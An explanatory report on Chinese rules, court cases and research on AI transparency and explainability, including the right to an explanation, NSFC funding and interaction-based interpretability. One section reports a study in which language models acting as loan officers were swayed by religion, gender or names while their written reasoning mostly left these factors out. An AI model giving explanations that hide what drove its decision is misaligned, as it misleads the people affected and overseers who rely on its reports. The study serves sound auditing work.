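# Transparency and explainability in Chinese AI regulation and research, and what they mean for verifying model behaviour across borders

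## Transparency, explainability and verification: the terms and the Chinese rule-makers

Chinese rules on AI transparency and explainability require companies to tell users, the public or the state about the AI systems they run. Most date from 2021 or later. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, rules on synthetic media ("deep synthesis") and generative AI followed in 2023, and rules on labelling AI-generated content came into force in September 2025, according to *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, from the legal guide Legal 500. Over the same years, Chinese universities and companies produced a body of research on what happens inside neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most modern AI.

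How useful transparency is to an outsider depends on who receives the information and what it contains. An on-screen notice to users, a confidential report to an agency and a research paper on a model's inner workings can all be called transparency. A government in Washington or Brussels that wants to know whether a Chinese model behaves as its developer claims would get very different help from each, as would officials in Beijing examining an American model.

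### What a refused loan could reveal

Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan through an app and a model rejects the application. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, Wang (2024) explains that the designer of such a model chooses a target variable, here creditworthiness, gathers customer data, then selects the inputs that seem relevant and gives each a weight. The data can include online purchases, social network activity and other online behaviour. Such models help small businesses with thin financial records, which manual review serves badly, but they also make a refusal hard to understand. The score can change depending on which variables are available, and applicants may be disadvantaged by traits they share with others in the same risk category, regardless of their own merit. Wang adds that people who do little online may leave too little data for a fair assessment.

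The least the shopkeeper could get is notice that an algorithm is in use. The app states that a model assesses applications, and perhaps what kinds of data it uses in general terms, but doesn't explain why this application failed.

Reasons for a single decision go further. The lender might reply that the shop had traded for less than a year and had paid two suppliers late, and the shopkeeper could then object that the suppliers were paid on time. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people require an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects their rights and interests, and lets them reject a decision that rests on automation alone (English text in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*). Pi (2023), in *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability*, calls reasons of this kind a local explanation, which helps people question or correct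 one case but cannot show whether the system treats all cases consistently. That requires a global explanation of how the whole model works, which is harder to obtain for a deep neural network and may reveal trade secrets.

A regulator could ask for technical documents, which might list the model's inputs, describe the training data and report how often the model errs for different groups of applicants. An official could then notice a pattern that no single applicant can see. The shopkeeper would normally see none of these documents. They would not necessarily go to China's main AI regulator either, because the national filing duty for algorithms covers services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. A loan model falls more naturally to the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which, according to Legal 500, supervises AI in financial services.

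Finally, researchers could try to explain the refusal from the model's internals. They would run the application through the model, record its internal activity, look for the part that seems to produce the refusal, then alter that part and see whether the decision changes. If this worked, it would show what the model responded to, including things the lender never noticed. It requires access to the model's parameters, which the shopkeeper does not have, and current methods still explain large models only partially.

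### Checking a claim from outside

Reasons look like the most useful of these to an ordinary person, and a large language model can write them fluently as a "chain of thought" before its answer. There is good evidence that such reasons can omit factors that influenced the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, act as loan officers on up to 2,500 synthetic applications. For each attribute tested, another language model rewrote the applications in two versions meant to differ only in that attribute. The team then counted the pairs in which the decision flipped. If the attribute makes no difference, flips should go in both directions about equally often; a clear surplus in one direction means that the attribute affects decisions. To limit chance findings, the team required stronger evidence when it tested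 more attributes. It classed an attribute as an "unverbalized bias" if the attribute passed this test and the written reasoning cited it as a justification in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

A single sentence about religion changed some of the decisions made by Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the American company Anthropic. It approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often on identical finances, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of replies, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem when refusing and a tolerable one when approving. QwQ-32B favoured female applicants and applicants with minority-sounding names by 2.2 points each, again mostly without citing either factor.

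These effects are small and come from invented applications. Arcuschin and colleagues treat each factor as a candidate for further audit, not as a finding of discrimination. The rewriting can also introduce unintended differences, and a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes. Still, when the team planted hidden biases in a model, the method detected 85% of them. A shopkeeper who receives a well-written explanation from a language model has some reason to doubt that it gives the real cause.

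The experiment is also a simple case of verification, in which one party uses evidence it can trust to check another party's claim about an AI model. Suppose the lender claims that its model ignores religion. Telling people that a model is in use does not help them check that claim. The reasons given for a decision come from the lender or the model itself, so they are only more testimony from the side being checked. Documents in a regulator's files may help the regulator, particularly if it can test them against the running system, but a foreign government would first have to see the file and then trust both the company that wrote it and the officials who accepted it.

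Sending in paired applications and comparing the replies requires much less trust. Arcuschin and colleagues didn't need access to any model's internals, and they could run the same test on a Chinese model as on American ones. But the method has two weaknesses. It detects only the factors that a person or a model proposed for testing, and its results apply only to the model that answered the queries. If the lender runs a different version, the tester has learned little about the loans. Looking inside the model might help with the first weakness but does not by itself address the second, because someone still has to establish that the model under study is the one in use.

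For China and other countries, then, the practical question is which of these kinds of disclosure a foreign party could rely on.

### One Chinese word for two ideas

Writers in English use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely. XAI Tutorials' *Terminology* cites the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which says interpretability implies some understanding of how the technology works, while explainability implies that a wider range of users can understand why or how it reached a conclusion. In this usage, the lender's reply to the shopkeeper concerns explainability, and the researchers' work on the model's internals concerns interpretability.

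Chinese uses one term, 可解释性, for both "explainability" and "interpretability". The translator of *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft law by a group of scholars (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), pointed out the ambiguity in a note and used "explainability" throughout. Article 6 of the draft, on "transparency and explainability", would require AI companies to provide and explain basic information about a product, its purpose and its main operating mechanisms. In the loan case, a general notice might be enough to comply. Article 35 would separately give people whom the system significantly affects a claim to an explanation. Neither article requires anyone to study the model's internals, but if the translator had written "interpretability" in Article 6, an English reader could easily have thought that companies had to.

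Legal scholars writing in Chinese face the same problem. 黃 (Huang), in *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐* (roughly, "The legal meaning of AI explainability and its practice"), splits the computer scientists' term into two parts. The article uses the English word "interpretability" for explanation that people can understand, and "transparency" for technical methods such as taking a model apart or imitating it with a simpler one. This nearly reverses the Royal Society's usage. Huang reports that scholars still dispute whether the lawyers' "right to an explanation" matches the computer scientists' term. The article proposes that the law should require information an affected person can use, such as the most important factors, an outline of the training data, and information about people who received similar decisions. It would not require source code or the exact weight of each factor.

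So the appearance of 可解释性 in a Chinese document settles very little. One has to look at what the company must hand over, and to whom. (The word 安全 causes a similar problem, since it means both "safety" and "security", and English titles of Chinese AI standards vary accordingly.)

### Which Chinese norms bind

China makes heavy use of both binding rules and voluntary guidance, and whether a company discloses anything may depend on which applies. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a binding rule does, yet carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

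| Norm | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Personal Information Protection Law (2021) |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, China's cabinet | Yes | None among the main AI-specific instruments |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and other central agencies, alone or jointly | Yes, within limits set from above | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) |
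| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State standards authorities | Yes | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | State standards authorities | No, unless a company declares that it follows the standard or another rule requires it | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services |
| Guidance | Various bodies | No | AI Safety Governance Framework (first version 2024) |

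The Legislation Law sets the upper half of this order. In China Daily's English text, *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), laws rank above administrative regulations, which rank above departmental rules. Departmental rules are binding, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), and are the main instruments for regulating AI. They include the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, which have titles such as "provisions" or "measures". Under Article 91, a departmental rule may add to the obligations of citizens or organisations only where a law, or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, provides grounds for it. For AI, the usual grounds are the statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A 2025 amendment added a direct mention of AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but without detailed duties for companies.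 Rules from different agencies have equal authority, and the State Council decides when they conflict.

Standards are governed by the *Standardization Law of People’s Republic of China* (2017), available in English from SESEC. No company may sell or supply a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. The state only "encourages" the use of recommended standards, but companies must disclose which standards they follow, and they face civil liability if their products or services don't meet them. Officials and companies also treat recommended standards as a reference for compliance, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in China*, so ignoring one may be unwise even where it is legal.

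The rules relevant to the loan case sit at different levels. The shopkeeper's right to an explanation is binding, but it takes up only one sentence of the Personal Information Protection Law. A 2021 standard from the People's Bank of China, the central bank, gives more detailed criteria for judging whether a financial algorithm is explainable, but Wang notes that the standard is not legally binding.

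### Who makes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online services and AI. It has led the drafting of most AI-specific rules and runs the process by which companies file their algorithms with the state. In April 2026 it began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, whose targets include missing filings and missing content labels.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes the AI industry and helps write its technical standards, which gives it an interest in rules that companies can accept. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition and consumer protection, including algorithmic discrimination. It also handles national standardisation, and in November 2026 it announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, as reported in Xinhua's *China leads development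 of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC's guidance. It writes most Chinese AI safety standards and published the AI Safety Governance Framework. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under MIIT, issues no binding rules, but its staff help shape them. For example, Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT, was one of the seven drafters of the scholars' AI law.

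That draft has no legal force, and as of December 2026 China has no comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026; roughly, "China will speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation") reported on 4 November that a planning official had promised faster work on one. For now, companies' duties to disclose and explain are spread across general statutes, the rules of several agencies and a growing number of standards.

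## 2017–2021: from ethical principles to a legal right to an explanation

Explainability entered Chinese AI policy as a research goal. In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Its passage on machine learning theory called for AI with "high explainability" (高可解释性) that could also handle cases unlike those it learned from. Explainability was a scientific problem because researchers struggled to work out why deep neural networks performed well. The plan also called for an "open and transparent" system for supervising AI, but it gave users no right to any information.

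Two years later, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight governance principles. One, on safety and control, was that AI systems should keep improving their "transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability". The committee addressed discrimination separately, in a principle on fairness. Explainability was thus mainly a concern for the people who build and supervise AI, and only indirectly for the people affected by it.

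The same committee published more detailed ethical norms in September 2021. Article 12, which Pi quotes, adds "comprehensibility" to the 2019 list and extends the list to the design, implementation and application of algorithms. It also sets the longer-term aim of making AI systems "verifiable" (可验证), without specifying who would verify them. The norms are not legally binding.

Meanwhile, two disputes had turned algorithms into a consumer and labour issue. One was about price discrimination, known in Chinese as 大数据杀熟 (roughly, "using big data to fleece regulars"), in which a platform works out from customers' records that they will pay more and quotes them a higher price. According to Wen and Zhu (2025), *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (roughly, "From consumer rights to personal information protection"), ten platforms, including JD.com and Meituan, signed a pledge in April 2021 not to do this. The other was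 about delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described riders running red lights to meet delivery times that the platforms' software kept shortening. In July 2021 seven government agencies told food delivery platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to set riders' targets.

In September 2021, the CAC and eight other bodies made explaining results to the public official policy by issuing guiding opinions on algorithms. Officials were to press companies to disclose their algorithms' basic principles, optimisation goals and decision criteria, and to "explain algorithm results" (做好算法结果解释). The optimisation goal might be the most useful disclosure for a rider, since it could show whether the software prioritised speed over safety. The issuing bodies also cited disorder in online information and risks to "ideological security". Wang Menglu, whose 2024 article described how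 loan models work, notes that the opinions set a three-year plan and made companies responsible for the results of their algorithms. Shoppers could not enforce the opinions, however, because they were instructions to regulators and companies.

By then the legislature had already created a right that individuals could invoke, in the Personal Information Protection Law. It passed the law on 20 August 2021, a month before the ethical norms and the guiding opinions appeared, so it did not simply turn the principles into law one after another.

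### What the 2021 law requires

Some of the provisions that matter most here were added late, according to the drafters' reports reproduced in the gazette of the National People's Congress Standing Committee (2021). The first draft, presented in October 2020, already contained rules on automated decisions. In April 2021 the drafters proposed that companies using such decisions for marketing offer an option that ignores the customer's personal traits. On 17 August they added the ban on unreasonable price differences, after committee members and the public had asked for a rule aimed at 杀熟. On 19 August they added a right to sue a company that rejects a person's request. The committee adopted the law on 20 August, and it took effect on 1 November.

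Under Article 73, automated decision-making means using a computer program to analyse or assess a person's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status, and to make a decision. This definition covers credit scoring.

| Provision | What the company must do | Who learns something |
|---|---|---|
| Article 24, first paragraph | Make automated decisions transparent and their results fair; avoid unreasonable differences in price or other terms | Not specified |
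| Article 24, second paragraph | Offer a non-personalised option, or an easy way to refuse, with automated marketing and content | The user, who learns that there is a choice |
| Article 24, third paragraph | Explain a decision with a major effect on request; accept a refusal of purely automated decisions | The person affected |
| Article 48 | Explain its rules for handling personal information on request | Anyone whose information it handles |
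| Articles 55 and 56 | Assess the impact before using automated decisions; keep the report for at least three years | The company, and regulators if they inspect |

The first paragraph of Article 24 is the broadest and vaguest. It does not define transparency, and the word "unreasonable" leaves room for price differences a company can justify, perhaps a discount for new customers.

The second paragraph is easier to apply. In a case that the Beijing Internet Court included in its *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*, an online course provider made users enter their occupation, school grade and English level before they could log in. The provider argued that personalised courses were its only business model. The court rejected this argument, partly because a company that personalises content must also offer an option that is not personalised. It ordered the provider to delete the data,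 apologise and pay 2,900 yuan.

The right to an explanation is in the third paragraph. The Chinese verb is 说明, an everyday word for giving an account, and the term 可解释性 (explainability) does not appear. The English version of the law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), uses the phrase "request clarification", which sounds even weaker. The wording does not require a company to use a model whose internals anyone can interpret.

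The right to refuse a decision is narrower than the right to an explanation because it applies only when a company decides by automation alone. If a lender has an employee sign off on each rejection, it could still owe the applicant an explanation, but the applicant could no longer refuse the decision as purely automated.

Article 48 does not require a major effect, but it covers only a company's general rules on what data it collects, why it collects them, how it uses them and how long it keeps them. A company could therefore give every customer the same answer.

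The impact assessment contains more, because Article 56 requires the company to examine whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, what effects and security risks individuals face, and whether the safeguards are effective and proportionate to the risk. For a loan model, the assessment could be the best evidence of whether the lender ever looked for unfair results. But the law does not settle whether the public will ever see these reports, as the legal news site China Justice Observer pointed out. Regulators can inspect and copy a company's records under Article 63, but borrowers have no equivalent power.

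### Asking why the loan was refused

The right to an explanation belongs to individuals, so the shopkeeper from the earlier example has it if they applied in their own name. If the shop is a company and the company applied, it is less certain that the owner has the right, because the law protects information about natural persons. The owner might have to show that the lender had scored them personally.

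The request goes to the "personal information processor", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. The processor can be hard to identify when an app, a bank and an outside scoring firm are all involved. If two of them decide jointly, Article 20 lets the shopkeeper approach either. If the scoring firm only follows the bank's instructions, the request goes to the bank.

The decision must also have a "major effect" on the shopkeeper's rights and interests. A refusal that forces the shop to close would presumably count, but a refusal to raise a credit limit slightly might not. Wang Menglu notes that Chinese law provides no criteria for deciding which effects are major.

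The law is also unclear about what the lender must then tell the shopkeeper. An explanation could be as brief as "Your overall score was too low", or it could list the factors that lowered the score most, with the data behind them. Only the second would let the shopkeeper spot a mistake, but the law does not specify which is required and sets no deadline for a reply.

Two less prominent rights may help more. Article 45 entitles people to a copy of their personal information, and Article 46 lets them have errors corrected. If the lender wrongly recorded late payments to suppliers, and the records count as the shopkeeper's personal information, the shopkeeper could use these rights to find the error and have it corrected, even when the explanation is poor.

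If a model alone made the decision, the shopkeeper can also refuse to accept it. But Article 24 does not expressly grant a right to human intervention, to present one's case or to contest the result. It also does not require the lender to approve the loan.

Finally, if a company rejects the shopkeeper's request, Article 50 requires it to give reasons and allows the shopkeeper to sue. It is less clear whether the shopkeeper can sue without making a request first. DataGuidance reported that the Guangzhou Internet Court, in a dispute over sending personal data abroad, held that people must ask a company for access or deletion, and be refused, before they can sue. But people can go straight to court to enforce the rights to be informed and to decide, according to Morgan Lewis' *Chinese Court Concluded Landmark Case on Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Information* (2024). The right to an explanation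 resembles both kinds of right, because people request an explanation and are also informed by it.

If the shopkeeper claims damages, Article 69 requires the lender to prove that it was not at fault. The shopkeeper still has to show that the handling of their data infringed their rights and caused harm, which is difficult without knowing how the model works. For serious violations, regulators can impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

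### How the European rules differ

The closest foreign model is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It generally protects people from purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 24 of the Chinese law is stricter in this respect. Wang Menglu points out that it has no such exceptions, so a Chinese lender cannot defend an automated refusal by showing that the applicant ticked a consent box.

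European borrowers are better protected after an automated decision. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the GDPR gives them the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Its preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision, which would settle whether the shopkeeper's case meets the threshold.

China put the right to an explanation in the body of its law. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, but elsewhere it requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase European courts have since interpreted quite strictly. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the explanation must allow the customer to understand and challenge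 the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). In November 2025 a German court applied similar reasoning to SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, after a person with a score of 85.96% failed to get a loan. SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and their weights, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

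### Chinese users in court

Chinese courts have heard several disputes in which a user challenged an algorithm's result. In the reported cases, the courts decided mostly under contract, consumer or tort law and relied little on the right to an explanation.

In the best-known price case, a customer surnamed Hu sued the travel company Trip.com over the price of a hotel room. An appeal court in Shaoxing upheld an award of 6,045.48 yuan in January 2022, according to Caixin's *Trip.com Loses Lawsuit Over Undisclosed Third-Party Bookings* (2022). The court criticised Trip.com for allowing price gouging on its platform, but the company lost because it had not told Hu that the room came from a third-party agent. That omission amounted to fraud regardless of what the pricing algorithm had done.

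A court examined an algorithm much more closely in a dispute over one yuan. In October 2019 a customer saw a delivery fee of 6 yuan while choosing food, and then paid 7. The platform explained to the Beijing Internet Court that it had estimated the first fee from the phone's location and calculated the second from the delivery address. To check this, the judge went to the company's premises, compared the order's back-end log with the evidence, and had ten other orders drawn at random for a time and place the judge chose. The two locations differed in four of the ten orders. Using the phone's location gave a shorter distance in three of those and a longer one in the fourth. The court found no fraud, but held that the platform should have warned customers that the first figure was an estimate. It awarded the customer one yuan, and an appeal court upheld the judgment.

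This is verification, because someone with legal authority checked the company's account against records that the company had not selected. But the check covered only a simple calculation and a small sample of ten orders.

In another Beijing case, a dating app blocked a man who worked for a financial company and warned other users not to send him money. He sued for damage to his reputation, and learned only through the lawsuit why the algorithm had flagged him. The app's operator explained that its anti-fraud system had repeatedly detected words such as "finance", "fund" and "add me on WeChat" in his chats within a short period. The court accepted this, found no sign that the system had targeted him or discriminated against a group, and dismissed the claim. It gave weight to the fact that staff had reviewed the case and unblocked the account after he complained.

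The most useful case for users appeared in the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (roughly, "Typical cases involving AI") in September 2025. A user surnamed Tang had posted about 200 characters of advice on holiday jobs and driving lessons. The platform's detection tool classed the post as unlabelled AI content, so the platform hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang insisted that no AI was involved.

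The court accepted that platforms may screen for AI content and that users should normally produce some evidence of their own authorship, such as drafts. But people don't usually keep drafts of a short post written on the spot. The platform controlled both the tool and the judgment based on its output, so it had to prove or explain its finding. It submitted the details of its algorithm filing, but the court could not tell whether they had anything to do with the dispute. The platform's human reviewers had looked for very obvious human emotion in the text, a test the court found unscientific and unpersuasive. The platform had to restore the post and delete the record of the violation; it appealed, then withdrew the appeal.

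Tang won for breach of contract. The court treated the platform's lack of an explanation as a failure of proof rather than ordering it to produce one. This may be a more practical remedy, since a company that stays silent loses the case. The judgment's reach is uncertain because "typical cases" guide lower courts but are not binding precedents, according to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*, and because a hidden post is much simpler to explain than a credit score.

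Such success appears to be unusual. Wen and Zhu report that consumers very rarely win price discrimination cases, and that some platforms have switched from charging regular customers more to excluding them from promotions. Regulators issued further rules against price discrimination in January 2026 (Sixth Tone, *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More*, 2026).

The right is untested against the state. Wang Xixin (2026), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *China*, a country report for the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, that Article 24 should bind government bodies because Article 33 applies the law to them. But Wang knows of no case in which a citizen has sued the government over an automated decision. In 2022, when people planned a protest over a banking fraud, officials in Henan province turned their COVID-19 health codes red, which stopped them from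 travelling. After a public outcry, a few low-ranking officials were demoted.

### Whether the right can be enforced

Chinese legal scholars disagree about the value of Article 24. An Jincheng (2023) writes in *算法透明层次论* (roughly, "On the levels of algorithmic transparency") that some consider algorithmic transparency very important and others think it achieves almost nothing. An defends transparency, partly because it restrains the power of those who run algorithms and respects the dignity of the people affected, but finds Article 24 too general to resolve the key questions.

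Judges have the same difficulty. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen, who work at a district court in Shanghai, complain that courts lack consistent standards for reviewing explanations. In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* (2024) (roughly, "Judicial development and review of the rules on explaining algorithms"), they propose that courts ask four questions: whether the decision had a major effect, whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, whether the explanation was detailed enough for the setting, and what liability follows under ordinary civil law. In the loan case, this would at least give the shopkeeper grounds to argue that "your score was too low" is inadequate, but courts have no duty to adopt the proposal.

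There is no agreement on who should hold the right. Yang Jianxun (2026), in *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作* (roughly, "Public and private law in allocating the right to algorithmic explanation"), would limit the right in private dealings to people who have a specific legal relationship with the decision-maker and are significantly affected by the decision. In the public sphere, Yang would extend it to anyone whose basic rights an automated decision harms, even indirectly.

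Trade secrecy is the main argument against a strong right to an explanation. *The Legal Status and Regulating Pathway of Algorithms in Private Law* (2024) points out that a company can protect an algorithm as a trade secret even where it cannot patent it. Wang Menglu adds that disclosing source code could let competitors copy a model, and that borrowers who know how a lender weighs each input could adjust what they submit. The risk of people gaming the system is even clearer with the dating app, because a fraudster who knows the trigger words will avoid them.

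These objections hardly apply to Huang's proposal, which leaves out source code and exact weights. The two or three factors that led to a particular rejection reveal little about the rest of the model. If a dispute depends on confidential details, a judge can examine them without passing them to the other side. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that EU law takes this approach. The scoring company may withhold its algorithm from the customer, but business secrecy does not stop it from giving the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The Beijing judge who inspected the delivery platform's logs did something similar without needing a special rule.

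That solution depends on a court or regulator that can compel access and that both sides accept. A foreign authority investigating a Chinese company has neither that power nor that acceptance. Article 41 of the same law requires companies to get approval from the Chinese authorities before giving foreign courts or law enforcement agencies personal information stored in China, and the logs behind an individual decision will usually contain such information.

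## 2017–2023: Chinese research on explaining neural networks before large language models

While lawyers argued over what a lender owes a refused borrower, Chinese computer scientists worked on the scientific problem raised in the State Council's 2017 plan. They also wanted to know why neural networks sometimes fail in ways that no person would.

### The "third generation" of AI

Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang (2020), of Tsinghua University, set out the problem in *迈向第三代人工智能* (roughly, "Towards the third generation of AI"), a year before the CAC and other agencies called on companies to explain their algorithms' results. They divided existing AI into two generations. In the first, programs reasoned with symbols and rules, as IBM's chess program Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion in 1997. People can follow this reasoning, but someone has to supply the knowledge, and the programs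 work poorly with incomplete information. The second generation is deep learning, in which a network finds patterns in large amounts of data. It is far better at recognising images and speech, but people cannot easily follow how it reaches a result, and tiny changes to the input can cause errors.

The Tsinghua team tested an image classifier called Inception v3, which recognised a photo of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After the team added noise too faint for a person to notice, the classifier labelled the photo a dog with 99.99% confidence. Neuron 147, in a late layer of another network, helped to explain such errors. It responded most strongly to one detail of a bird's head. Pictures of people, horses and beer bottles containing a similar fragment also activated it, and the network classified them as birds.

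Zhang Bo and colleagues concluded that deep learning works with numerical features, whereas people think in meaningful parts such as a head, legs and a tail. They thought explainable AI had to connect the two, so their third generation of AI would combine human knowledge with data. One design would use a symbolic part for reasoning alongside a neural part for perception. The other would do everything inside a neural network, with words and facts converted into lists of numbers.

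The team also tried to explain existing networks with a technique that attaches an adjustable gate to every channel in each layer, then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original. The channels still open matter most for a given image. But the team admitted that methods of this kind "force" (强行) an explanation onto a finished model, and that the explanation may not match how the model works. As an alternative, the team changed the training itself by adding a penalty that pulls a network's image features towards topics taken from accompanying text.

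An English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, came out in 2023, when large language models could already answer questions fluently without a separate symbolic component. Combining rules with learning remained mainly a funding goal.

### What the state paid for

By 2020, the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, was inviting proposals for explainable AI based on the science of complex systems. Its call, *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索* (roughly, "guided original exploration"), suggested the clean use of coal and oil as one application.

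A larger programme followed, the major research plan on "explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods". In its 2022 guide for applicants, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, the foundation aimed to end deep learning's status as a "black-box algorithm" and to support China's leading position in international technological competition. Applicants were to work on the mathematical principles of deep learning, new methods that combine rules with learning, and uses of AI in science.

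NSFC published further calls in its *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023), its *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) and the 2026 edition of the same guide. The amounts below are planned spending on direct costs only.

| Year | Planned projects | Implied total, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 at 0.8 million yuan; 6–8 at 3 million | 34–44 |
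| 2023 | 25–30 at 0.8 million; 6–8 at 3 million | 38–48 |
| 2025 | About 15 at 0.4 million; 6 at 3 million; 3 at 8–12 million | 48–60 |
| 2026 | About 5 at 2 million; 4 at 3–5 million | 22–30 |

These four rounds total between 142 and 182 million yuan, or roughly $20–25 million. In 2024 the foundation offered up to 0.8 million yuan for a small project and about 3 million for a larger one, according to a notice from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

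Much of the money was for work that few people would call explanation, such as combustion in aircraft engines in 2022, and fusion reactors, semiconductor imaging and enzymes for extreme conditions in 2026. The foundation also funded theory. In 2025 it asked for research on why large models can reason in several steps, and in 2026 for explanations of sudden instabilities in training, tested on models of at least a billion parameters. It also invited proposals in 2025 for combining logic with deep learning to prove theorems, which is close to what Zhang Bo and colleagues had in mind. Only occasionally did it ask for explanations meant for a system's users, as in a 2025 call for explainable models that diagnose rare diseases.

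### Splitting an output into word combinations

The foundation also supported Zhang Quanshi's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which by 2023 had written more than 20 papers on a mathematical theory of explanation. The group studies which combinations of words, image regions or table entries a model's output depends on. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), Jie Ren, Li and colleagues give the example of "take it easy", which means "calm down" only when all three words are present.

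To measure such an effect, one hides words from the model and records how its output changes. Let S be a set of words, and let v(T) be the model's score when only the words in T are visible. The interaction of S is then:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here |S| is the number of words in S. The full set counts positively, sets with one word fewer count negatively, sets with two fewer count positively, and so on. This removes the separate effects of the smaller combinations. The formula comes from game theory, where the economist John Harsanyi used it in 1963 to measure what a coalition of players gains by acting together.

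*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to "green hand", an expression for a beginner. Suppose a model gives the word "beginner" the following scores:

| Visible words | Score v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| "hand" | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| Both | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7 |

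The three interactions add up to the full score of 2.0, and 1.7 of it comes from the phrase. The group often uses the logarithm of the odds as its score, where 0 means a 50% probability and 2.0 means about 88%.

The Shapley value, a more common method, gives each word a single number by dividing every interaction equally among the words involved, as *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) explains. In this example "green" would get 0.2 + 0.85 = 1.05 and "hand" would get 0.95. These figures allocate credit correctly, but they don't show that neither word has much effect alone.

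The formula works less well when any one of several words is enough to produce an effect. For example, if a review calls the service "terrible" and the food "awful", either word alone might lower the score from 0 to −2, and both together might also give −2. The interaction of the pair is then −2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +2, which is positive even though both words are negative. Later papers therefore add "OR" interactions, which take effect when any word in a set is present. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses this same pair of words. Adding OR interactions makes the result easier to read, but the analyst then has to decide how much of the output to assign to each type of interaction.

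### Whether a few patterns are enough

Jie Ren and colleagues proved that the interactions always add up to the model's output, whichever words are hidden, and they treat this as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful. The proof is sound, but the result holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, so it cannot show that a network reasons in concepts. Evidence could disprove the group's other claim, that only a few interactions matter.

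The evidence for that claim is fairly good, at least for small inputs. Jie Ren and colleagues tested networks that judged the sentiment or grammar of sentences, recognised handwritten digits, or made predictions from tables such as census data. For most of these networks, 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate the output. The interactions also helped to locate mistakes. For example, one network marked a sentence down for containing "she was", which is grammatically correct.

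The next tests used functions whose patterns were already known. In y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, for example, each product adds to the result only if all its variables are 1. On one set of such functions, the method found exactly the right patterns, while a competing measure scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. On two networks trained to imitate similar functions, the method scored 0.97 and 0.98, and the competitor 0.87 and 0.90. These tests suit the method because the patterns are mostly the all-or-nothing combinations that it defines.

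Qihan Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove that few interactions suffice. Their proof needs three conditions:

- Interactions among very many inputs have no effect.
- On average, the model becomes more confident as more of the input is visible.
- Its confidence does not collapse when part of the input is hidden.

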